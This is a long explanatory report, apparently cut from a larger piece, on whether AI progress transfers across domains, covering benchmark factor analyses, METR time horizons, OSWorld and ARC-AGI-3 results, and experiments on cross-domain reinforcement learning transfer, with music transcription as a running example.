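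Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied the method to the data behind the ECI. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, and all its weights were positive, so models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the rest. Researchers call such a component a general factor. The name comes from general intelligence, which the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 to explain why people's test scores correlate.

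After that component was removed, only one other stood out, and it was borderline significant compared with random data. Models scored high on it if they were bad at vision and FrontierMath Tier 4 but good at agentic tasks, which involve taking many steps with tools such as a computer. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, which is why the component is called "Claudiness".

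Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but a weak domain would improve through transfer from progress elsewhere in a deep world, while in a contingent world someone would have to work on it.

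Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's concentration on agentic programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. By June 2026, though, Claude Fable 5 was well ahead of GPT-5.5 on FrontierMath Tier 4. Anthropic may have invested in mathematics, or general improvement may have been enough, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

### How many dimensions there are

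Researchers disagree about how many dimensions benchmark scores have. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two dimensions worked best for their data on 84 models and 133 benchmarks. The first was general capability, and the second separated long-document and coding tasks from competition mathematics and web search. Kearns's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), covered 19 language and reasoning tasks. A statistical test indicated five factors, although one of them accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared.

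The answer depends partly on which models and tests researchers include. The ADeLe Team, a group that proposes a different way of measuring AI abilities, points out that an ability shared by every model in a sample cannot explain differences between them, so an analysis of correlations between their scores will not find it. The same is true of an ability that every model lacks. For example, if all the models fail at music transcription, adding a transcription benchmark will not reveal a new dimension of ability.

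A single scale would also fail if it included people. Most people can solve abstract visual puzzles that language models failed at for years, but do badly on graduate-level science questions that many of those models answered well. The ECI formula would have to rate people above those models to fit the puzzle scores and below them to fit the science scores.

The general factor may also change over time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared groups of models from different periods on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The first component's share was 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% for four released from September 2024, when models trained to reason in steps appeared. Krakauer interprets the drop as a sign of growing specialisation but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm it. Another possible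 cause is that strong models were close to full marks on some of these benchmarks, so their scores there differed mostly by noise.

His other evidence for specialisation is weaker than it looks. After removing the first component from five benchmarks, he found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative and that the ten averaged −0.24. But the five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in that component, so removing it makes each model's remaining scores add up to about zero, and a high score on one benchmark has to be offset by lower scores on others. If the remaining scores vary equally, the average correlation has to be about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, whether or not models specialise. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics was still positively correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

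### Later models are better at nearly everything

Two unrelated skills will correlate if both improve over time. Suppose five models come out in successive years. Their developers work separately on algebra and on identifying birds from written descriptions, and progress in one does nothing for the other. Both scores happen to rise by an average of 10 points a year:

| Model | Year | Algebra score | Difference from algebra trend | Bird score | Difference from bird trend |
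|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 18 | −2 | 19 | +4 |
| B | 2 | 34 | +4 | 23 | −2 |
| C | 3 | 40 | 0 | 31 | −4 |
| D | 4 | 46 | −4 | 43 | −2 |
| E | 5 | 62 | +2 | 59 | +4 |

The models rank in the same order on both scores, so the rank correlation is 1. The ordinary correlation is 0.95. Once each score's trend over time is subtracted, the correlation is exactly 0, so a model that is good at algebra for its year is no more likely to be good at birds.

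Epoch AI warns that its own study has this problem. METR's time horizon results cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

Several researchers have tried to remove the effect. Krakauer subtracted a straight-line trend over time from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, did the same with 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations, where a configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting. Kearns controlled for model size instead, which has also tended to grow over the years. The correlations became weaker in all three studies, but a good deal remained:

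| Study | What the author removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of all variation | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | Model size | Average rank correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The size of the effect is uncertain. Zhu found a drop of 14.9 points, but the 95% interval runs from a drop of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3. Counting each model once, instead of once per reasoning setting, gave a drop of 24.1 points.

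Among models of the same age, those that do well in one domain therefore still tend to do well in others. This pattern could arise even if no skill helps another, because a company with more money, data and skilled staff can improve many skills separately. Its models will then beat those that a poorer rival releases in the same month.

Subtracting the trend can also remove too much. As Zhu notes, later models have better data, algorithms and training, so release date is a proxy for real progress. If a single ability rose steadily and improved every skill, removing the trend would hide most of its effect. The adjustment can show whether models of the same age differ consistently across domains, but not why models improve over time.

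### Predicting hidden scores

Predicting a hidden score from other scores is a harder test than describing scores already in the data. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce each model's benchmark results to a few numbers, from which they predicted its performance on other tasks.

Kearns compared three methods of predicting scores on 19 tasks, leaving out each task in turn. He estimated each model's abilities from the other 18 tasks, used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted task to estimate how it related to those abilities, and then predicted the highest 20%. The average squared error, on a transformed scale, was 3.56 for predictions from model size alone, 1.47 for Ruan and colleagues' method and 1.16 for a new method that combines model size with factor analysis. The new method's advantage over Ruan and colleagues' was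 not statistically significant. One task, "temporal sequences", contributed more than a quarter of the average error for every method.

Zhu ran a similar test on four benchmarks designed to resemble paid work. Release date and scale explained 46% of the variation in scores. A simple average of a model's results on the other 11 benchmarks explained 77%, so the average reflects a lot besides the model's age. Three factors explained 81%, but the simple average did better with prediction methods based on decision trees. The test was fairly easy because the 11 benchmarks used for each prediction included the other three work benchmarks. Zhu did not try leaving out all four work benchmarks at once.

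Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected 2,604 published scores, hid half of each model's scores and predicted the hidden ones with a median error of 4.6 points. They then simulated the release of each of 27 models, predicting its scores from the results of earlier models and some of its own scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one of the new model's scores revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

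The figure of 2.57 understates the typical prediction error because it counts each revealed score as an error of zero. Models in the data have an average of 31 scores. If ten are known, the median of all 31 errors is only the sixth smallest of the 21 actual prediction errors. The result for five known scores is less affected by this, and it suggests that a few tests are enough to roughly predict a new model's scores on many others.

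Some of this information crosses domains, so useful evidence about a programming benchmark may come from outside programming. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid every other benchmark in the same category as the one they were predicting, their prediction errors did not change detectably, but the errors grew when they hid the benchmarks that correlated most strongly with it.

All three studies predicted a model's score on a benchmark that other models had already been tested on. Kearns and Zhu needed those other models' scores to learn how the omitted benchmark related to the rest, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only benchmarks with scores for at least eight models. These methods cannot predict scores on a benchmark that no model has been tested on. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also note that audio and speech remain untested.

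The ADeLe Team's method estimates a model's chance of success on a new task without needing earlier scores on that task. It rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities, such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences, and compares those demands with the model's strengths. The team tested 15 language models on kinds of task that it had left out when fitting the method. Given one question that a model got right and one that the model got wrong, the method assigned the first a higher chance of success between 73% and 85% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would achieve 50%. For kinds of task used in fitting, the range was 78% to 88%.

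This test comes closest of these to forecasting a new domain, but the omitted tasks were still tasks for language models. The team says the method could be extended to multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text. To apply it to music transcription, someone would first have to work out which abilities the task demands and then measure them, and these may include abilities that reading and writing tasks don't test.

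### Domains without a benchmark

People choose which domains to benchmark, perhaps because progress in them seems likely, so the benchmarked domains are not a random sample. Ho and colleagues say that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Partial pooling gives more weight to the average across domains when the spread between them is small. If the benchmarked domains resemble one another more than they resemble the rest, a forecaster who relies on them will underestimate the spread and give the average too much weight in a domain like music transcription.

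The data also come mostly from general language models. If the best systems in a weak domain are specialised programs, they have no mathematics scores, so the correlations leave them out.

Even when scores in two domains are perfectly correlated, one domain can improve much faster than the other. Suppose a model scores 50% on two benchmarks, which have slopes of 2 and 0.2 in the ECI formula. A new model with 0.5 more capability would score 73% on the first and 52% on the second. Both benchmarks rank models by the same ability, but the gain is about nine times as large on the first.

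The most direct way to learn about an unmeasured domain is to test existing models on it. For music transcription, a forecaster could give the same recordings to eight or ten general models that accept audio and were released at about the same time. If the models ranked in the same order as on the ECI and scored clearly above zero, the next general model would probably do better too, and the slope would indicate by how much. If the two rankings were unrelated, the forecaster would have less reason to expect general progress to help and would need to look for evidence of method transfer. The test would detect only a strong relationship, since with eight models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

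## Growth rates compared across domains

Comparing growth rates across domains requires a common unit. METR's time horizon, unlike percentage points, provides one by rating tasks by how long they take people. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the measure to nine benchmarks in fields ranging from contest mathematics to self-driving.

### How METR converts scores into time horizons

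METR assumes that a model's chance of completing a task falls along an S-shaped curve as the task gets longer:

P(success) = σ(β × log₂(*h*/*t*)),

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, at which it succeeds half the time, β is the steepness of the curve and σ is the logistic function, as in the ECI formula. On METR's software tasks, β averages about 0.6, so each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or 1.8. A model with a horizon of one hour would then complete 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. For multiple-choice questions, METR also allows for the marks a model would get by guessing.

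For its own software tasks, METR fits the curve to a model's successes and failures on each task. Most published benchmark results are a single overall percentage, which cannot determine both *h* and β, so METR assumes β is 0.6 and finds the *h* that would produce the reported score. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that take people 2, 8 and 32 minutes. A model that scores 50% has a horizon of 8 minutes, and one that scores 27% has a horizon of 2 minutes.

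The shortcut is least reliable for very weak models. A score of 4% on this invented benchmark implies a horizon of 7.5 seconds if β is 0.6, but 35 seconds if β is 1.2. A score of 50% implies 8 minutes in both cases. METR also had to estimate many of the human times. For one set of mathematics problems, the researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. When METR tried the shortcut on its own software tasks, the results were usually within 25% of the full method's and always within a factor of two.

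### What METR found

Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and software were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and were doubling every 2 to 6 months. Horizons for visual computer use, where a model works from images of the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter. They were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind the other three domains.

Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with its time horizon doubling about every 20 months. METR measured this differently, using the distances Tesla's customers reported driving between disengagements, when the system stops driving and the person takes over. It converted those distances into times and multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) to estimate the length of drive the software completes without failure half the time. If failures occur at a constant rate and average one every 100 minutes, half of all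 69-minute drives will be free of them.

METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential. Its trend lines included only models that set a new record, so the lines could flatten but never fall. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original software measurements, argues that with a logistic fit, a new model that solves just one more task will almost certainly appear to continue the trend. This matters more for a single model's horizon than for growth over several years. METR (2026) reports that the choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, or one doubling, while software horizons doubled at least about ten times between 2019 and 2025.

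A second comparison, *Think Fast* (2026), found smaller differences in speed between domains. It tested models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and found that their horizons doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the category. The estimates are noisy because several categories contain few benchmarks. Horizons in the slowest category took only 1.6 times as long to double as those in the fastest, whereas Tesla's took about ten times as long as those on METR's fastest benchmarks. General models did all the tasks in *Think Fast*, but Tesla's system is a specialised product that doesn't automatically improve when a company releases a better general model.

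### How long a fiftyfold gap takes to close

How soon a lagging domain reaches software's present level depends far more on its growth rate than on its starting level. A domain whose horizon is 50 times shorter than software's is log₂(50), or about 5.6, doublings behind. It will reach software's present level in about 23 months if its horizon doubles every 4 months, but will take more than 9 years if its horizon doubles every 20 months.

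A weak domain can reach software's present level without catching up with software. If both horizons double every 4 months, the weak domain's horizon will stay 50 times shorter, and it will reach each level 23 months after software does. If the weak domain's horizon doubles only every 20 months, the gap will grow to a factor of 800 over the next 20 months, because software's horizon will double five times while the weak domain's doubles once.

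Growth rates also depend on the period measured. METR (2026) estimated that software horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. A weak domain would close a fiftyfold gap in about 16 months at the faster rate or three years at the slower one. The 89-day estimate may be slightly too short, because METR later corrected a mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier models.

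Some uses require a success rate far above 50%. If its failure rate is constant, a self-driving system that completes half of all one-hour drives without a disengagement reaches 99% only on drives shorter than a minute. Raising its success rate on one-hour drives to 99% takes about six doublings, or two years at a doubling time of 4 months but ten years at Tesla's rate. A domain can therefore improve exponentially for a long time before people notice much practical difference.

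### Where the comparison is weakest

METR had little evidence about domains where AI has short time horizons, which matter most for this question. Its main example was OSWorld, a test of computer use, so it could not tell whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate. It also pointed out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills its benchmarks hardly cover.

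METR has also acknowledged that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do within one or two years. This selection could mislead a forecaster. Suppose four of ten domains where AI is weak are about to improve quickly. If researchers build benchmarks for three of those four and only one of the other six, 75% of the measured domains will improve quickly, compared with 40% of all ten.

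The time horizon suits only domains where tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This relationship was clear in competitive programming but weak for questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suggests that questions about longer videos do not take many more steps to answer, because the questions themselves are about the same length. It left such benchmarks out of its main analysis.

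Music transcription probably has the same problem. A person takes longer to transcribe a ten-minute recording than a one-minute one, but much of the extra time goes to more of the same kind of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that a long task must be a coherent piece of work that people cannot easily split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. A forecaster would learn more from how quickly the share of wrong notes is falling on recordings of similar difficulty.

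### Computer use since 2025

Computer use is the best test of what happened next, because it was clearly weak in 2025 and researchers have continued to measure it. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 369 tasks in ordinary desktop and web applications and checked the results with programs. People completed 72% of the tasks, while the best model completed 12%. Models had trouble locating things on the screen and often lacked knowledge of how the software worked. In a sample of failed attempts, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks.

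By May 2025, the best score on OSWorld had risen to 42.5%, according to Ho's *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (2025). Ho expected it to pass 85% by the end of the year. The benchmark's original team released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on it in mid-2026, so Ho's forecast was probably somewhat early. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% and the best system built around a model had reached 90.2%, according to *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results by the software company Yutori.

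METR's formula can turn these scores into a rough growth rate. The median task takes people about two minutes. Assuming that every task takes that long and that β is 0.6, the horizon for computer use doubled about every 4.5 months between April 2024 and May 2025, and about every 4 months from then until August 2026. A steeper curve would lengthen both doubling times by the same proportion, so they would still be close to each other. Computer use seems to have kept improving at the pace METR had measured.

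*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the successor benchmark by XLANG Lab and collaborators, contains 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. To submit an expense claim in one task, the model has to follow a guide, find receipts in email, check them against bank records and respond to a message that arrives partway through. Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints. Full completion is the share of tasks where a model passes every checkpoint, while the partial score also gives credit for unfinished tasks.

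These are the highest results in the paper, all with a limit of 500 steps:

| Model | Actions per step | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% |

Partial scores don't reliably predict full completion. Four of the five rows have a partial score of about 49%, but their full-completion rates range from 13.0% to 18.5%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported partial scores of 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Both are large improvements on 54.8%, but they don't measure how many tasks the models finished. According to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), the official leaderboard had not changed since 25 June, so it had no full-completion score for GPT-6 Astra.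 Scores from different sources may also cover different tasks. *RSIAgent* (2026), for example, used a subset of 82 tasks.

Even the full-completion figure of 20.6% is consistent with steady growth. For tasks of 1.6 hours, METR's formula converts that score into a computer-use horizon of about 20 minutes, close to the 15 minutes implied by the August score on the easier benchmark. The horizon in early 2025 was about 2 minutes. METR measured a software horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, 36 times the computer-use horizon. The gap between the two domains was therefore still roughly what METR had found in 2025, even though computer use had improved greatly.

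Task length explains only part of the difficulty, however. In OSWorld 2.0's analysis by task length, no model fully completed a task longer than 163 minutes. Under METR's formula, a model with a 20-minute horizon should still complete about 14% of tasks of that length. Among tasks that take people less than 30 minutes, 44% were hard for the models and only 11% were easy. In one task, the model has to close a pop-up window that keeps moving. It works from a still image, so the window has moved by the time it clicks. A faster way of observing the screen might help with such tasks more than better reasoning would. OSWorld 2.0 concludes that trends in software time horizons transfer only partially to computer use.

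### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of puzzles that ordinary people can solve but that are hard for AI systems. In ARC-AGI-2, a model sees a few examples of a pattern being transformed and has to work out the rule. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each task. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with games that come without instructions. The model has to explore, discover the aim and achieve it. People solved all 135 games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score at launch, 0.37%, in tests by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark.

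Scores then rose within months. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the organisation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The March scores alone would have given a forecaster almost no sign of this rise.

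The scoring rule exaggerates how sudden the change was. The score for each level is calculated by dividing the number of actions a person needed by the number the model needed, then squaring the result and capping it at 100%. A model that completes every level with twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, and one with three times as many scores 11%. If a model already completed every level, it could go from 7.8% to 62.7% by using about 65% fewer actions. In practice, models also solved games that no model had solved before.

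Some of the early weakness came from the test conditions. The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI kept that reasoning and had the model summarise older material, it scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning between requests. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many people compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two came from different tests. On the standard harness, the score still rose very sharply between the two models, from 7.8% to 62.7%. But a low score may reflect a fixable problem in how a model connects to the task, and such a problem can disappear much faster than a gap in ability.

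### Whether becoming a benchmark helped

Both benchmarks gave developers a reason to work on the skills they measure. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (XLANG Lab, 2025) describes OSWorld's influence on other researchers and its use by Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies gave feedback on the corrected version or helped to fix it. ARC Prize offers money to encourage work on ARC-AGI-3 and has announced a first milestone award of $37,500 (ARC Prize, 2026). METR points out that anything a program can grade can become an environment for reinforcement learning.

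When a benchmark becomes a target for developers, its scores could rise in two ways. Developers may improve the underlying skill because they can now measure it and train for it. In that case, becoming a target is a real cause of progress, and a weak domain with no benchmark should improve more slowly. Developers may also produce models that are good at the benchmark's particular format but no better at similar work, in which case the scores overstate the progress.

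There is some evidence of the second effect in Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize credited its ARC-AGI-3 score to better reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that the model, unlike earlier ones, was developed after the benchmark's format became public. On Witness, a private benchmark of similar games, Claude Opus 5's gain over Claude Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Witness's creator, Guanghan Ning, thinks this pattern is consistent with training on data specific to such games, although his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

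The results for computer use look less like the product of training targeted at one benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, and the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take people about 48 times as long. With β at 0.6, the longer tasks alone should reduce its score to about 15%. Its full-completion rate was 20.6%, so task length can explain the drop without assuming that targeted training inflated the earlier score. However, the same laboratory built both benchmarks, so some preparation for the first could have helped with the second.

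None of this shows how fast computer use would have improved without OSWorld. A fair comparison would need similar skills that nobody had turned into a benchmark, and researchers would have had to test them secretly over the same period.

### Self-driving and robots

Self-driving suggests that targeting a task does not guarantee rapid progress on it. Companies worked on self-driving for years before it brought in much revenue, and drivers have recorded its failures in detail, yet Tesla's system improved at a fraction of the speed of software agents. Tesla may not represent the field well. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead, and Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but it does not publish the data METR would need. Tesla's drivers may also use the system mainly where they expect it to work, which would make its horizon look longer. The 20-month doubling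 time is therefore evidence that one product improved slowly up to 2025, but it is weak evidence about self-driving in general and does not measure progress in 2026.

For robots, METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Calculating a growth rate would require repeating the test with later models. The horizon would reach 100 minutes in under two years if it grew as fast as the one for computer use did, but would take more than nine years at the growth rate of Tesla's system.

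*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) attributes the success of software agents to conditions that other domains meet only partly, which is a reason to expect slower growth in those domains. Software agents read and write text or code, the form that language models handle best. Computer use replaces the text with images and mouse clicks. Robots also have to deal with physical movement, and a failed attempt can break something or take time to reset. But the horizon for computer use still grew about as fast as the one for software, so the lack of text seems to have set computer use back by about two years without slowing its growth.

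Music transcription resembles computer use more than it resembles driving. A text model cannot process sound, but a program can check the notes, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. The shortage of training recordings may still slow progress.

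## Experiments that train on one domain and test on another

To test whether training on one kind of task improves performance on others, researchers train a copy of a model on one family of tasks, then test the copy and the original on different tasks. The two differ only in the extra training, so if the copy does better on tasks it was not trained on, by more than chance would explain, the training caused the gain. Correlated scores alone cannot show that progress in mathematics causes progress elsewhere, because models that differ in mathematical ability also differ in age, size and budget.

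A higher score in these experiments may mean that the model reasons better, or only that it puts its answers where the grading program looks for them. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model scored 13% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, largely because it ignored the required answer format. Training it to imitate solutions to a different mathematical task raised the score to 55%, and reinforcement learning on that task then raised it to 65%. The paper attributes part of the first rise to format and the transfer to the reinforcement learning.

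### Training on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Both copies used the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating correct solutions from a larger model. The other learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. Each figure below is the average of four benchmarks:

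| Version of the model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks that need little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% for the reinforcement-learning copy's other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0%.)

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both improved the model's mathematics, but supervised fine-tuning more than halved its scores on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Huan and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning had changed the model's choice of words far more than reinforcement learning had, even on prompts unrelated to mathematics. Reinforcement learning changes the model less because it trains on answers the model already tends to give.

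The averages overstate the gain in other reasoning. About two thirds of the reinforcement-learning copy's gain comes from one planning benchmark, where its score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The starting score is lower than guessing would normally give on multiple-choice questions, so the copy probably improved partly by learning to answer in the expected form. On the other three benchmarks, which cover science, programming and healthcare, reinforcement learning added an average of 9.5 points and supervised fine-tuning less than 1. The 9.5-point gain is roughly a third of the 26 points that reinforcement learning added in mathematics.

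Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found less transfer. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain: mathematics, programming, or knowledge-heavy subjects. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised mathematics scores by 3.1 points and lowered the average score outside mathematics by 1.8 points. Within that average, programming scores rose, while scores on questions about fields such as law, medicine and finance fell.

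They also compared 18 published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Scores rose by an average of 2.9 points in the domains the developers had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in other domains. The comparison is noisy, since eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own training domains.

The two sets of experiments may have produced different results because their starting models had different prior training. Huan and colleagues used a model fresh from pre-training, whereas Hu and colleagues used one that had already learned to imitate the step-by-step reasoning of a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. If the first training in reasoning produces most of the improvement in other domains, Hu and colleagues' model had already made most of that improvement before their experiment began. Two of their other results fit this explanation. When they began with a Llama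 model that lacked that preparation, mathematics training raised scores elsewhere by 1.4 points. As training went on, the gap between the gain in mathematics and the gain elsewhere widened before levelling off.

### Domains that need their own data

Mathematics may also be unusually easy to improve by training on other domains. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on one domain at a time, using 3,000 examples from each of six domains. Performance on mathematics, programming and science improved after training on almost any of the six. Performance on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation (predicting what a program will do) improved substantially only after training on examples from the same domain.

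Three published 7-billion-parameter models trained mainly on mathematics and science scored 1% or less on Zebra puzzles, where the solver combines clues to work out who lives in which house. A model of the same size that Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained on all six domains, including Zebra puzzles, scored 39.4%.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, obtained a similar pattern from Qwen3-4B-Base, a smaller model, with 5,000 problems per domain. The table gives the change in percentage points between the first and last steps of training:

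| Training data | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The mathematics column probably exaggerates the transfer. Yang and colleagues' model started at about 40% on MATH-500 and finished between 58% and 66%. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same base model under different conditions and measured 71.6% before any training. Much of the apparent gain may therefore be ability that the model already had but Yang and colleagues' initial test didn't measure. The science column has the same problem. After mathematics training, the model scored 19.6% on questions with four options, still below the 25% it would get by guessing.

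Yin and colleagues provide a cleaner estimate. Training their model on conversation, with no mathematics problems deliberately included, raised its MATH-500 score from 71.6% to 79.2%. Training on mathematics itself raised it to 79.8%. They checked the errors and found that fewer came from bad reasoning, while format errors had been rare from the start. Training outside mathematics therefore improved the mathematics score, but by about 8 points here instead of 20.

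There is stronger evidence that performance on logic improves little with training on other domains. Yang and colleagues' model scored 97.7% on the logic test after training on logic problems, but no higher than 33% after training on any other domain.

Training in one domain can also reduce performance in another. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. With the order reversed, the science score reached 40.8%. Mixing the domains usually avoids such losses. *Vero* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on one category of visual task often left performance on other categories unchanged or worse, and that training on a mixture of categories removed the harm.

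### Drawing out skills from pre-training

Cheng, Hao and colleagues think pre-training explains which domains benefit. Their models' pre-training data probably included a great deal of mathematics, code and science. Reinforcement learning could then improve performance in those domains by getting the models to use skills they already had, and training on almost any kind of reasoning might do that. The data probably included far fewer logic puzzles and tables of the kind in the tests, so the models would have had fewer relevant skills to use.

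Earlier experiments reviewed in the paper support this idea. Researchers have made Qwen models better at mathematics by training them on a single example or rewarding them at random. Such training contains almost no information about mathematics, so the models must already have had the skill. The same methods work much less well on other families of models.

One way to test the idea is to measure pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. Suppose a model solves each of two problems on 10% of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves one problem on 90% of attempts and never solves the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 10% to 45%. But with 64 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one would solve only one, so training made the model more reliable without widening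 the range of problems it can solve.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues saw this happen on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Their 7-billion-parameter model beat its base version when each had few attempts, but lost its lead at 64 attempts. The 32-billion-parameter model kept its lead throughout. On Zebra puzzles, trained models of both sizes solved problems that their base versions did not solve even with many attempts, which suggests that training had taught them something new. The results also vary with the amount of randomness in the models' answers, so pass@*k* is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

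If the explanation is right, a domain that is scarce in pre-training data should gain little from training on other domains. Evidence against it would be a scarce domain that gained as much as mathematics, or a well-documented domain that gained nothing. Hu and colleagues may have found examples of the second kind, because law, medicine and finance all have enormous written literatures. A defender of the explanation could reply that questions in those fields often depend on remembering facts, which practice at reasoning cannot supply.

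The difficulty of the tests is a rival explanation. Several of the tests on which training in other domains helped least were also those on which the models started lowest. Even within mathematics and programming, training in other domains helped more on easy benchmarks than on hard ones. To separate the two explanations, researchers could pre-train several models on different quantities of logic puzzles, give them all the same mathematics training, and compare their logic scores. The studies here started from finished base models and inferred what their pre-training data contained.

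If the pre-training account is right, training general models on mathematics would do little to improve their music transcription, because they have little relevant skill to draw out. They are pre-trained on a lot of text about music, but recordings with matching lists of notes are scarce.

### From text to images and sound

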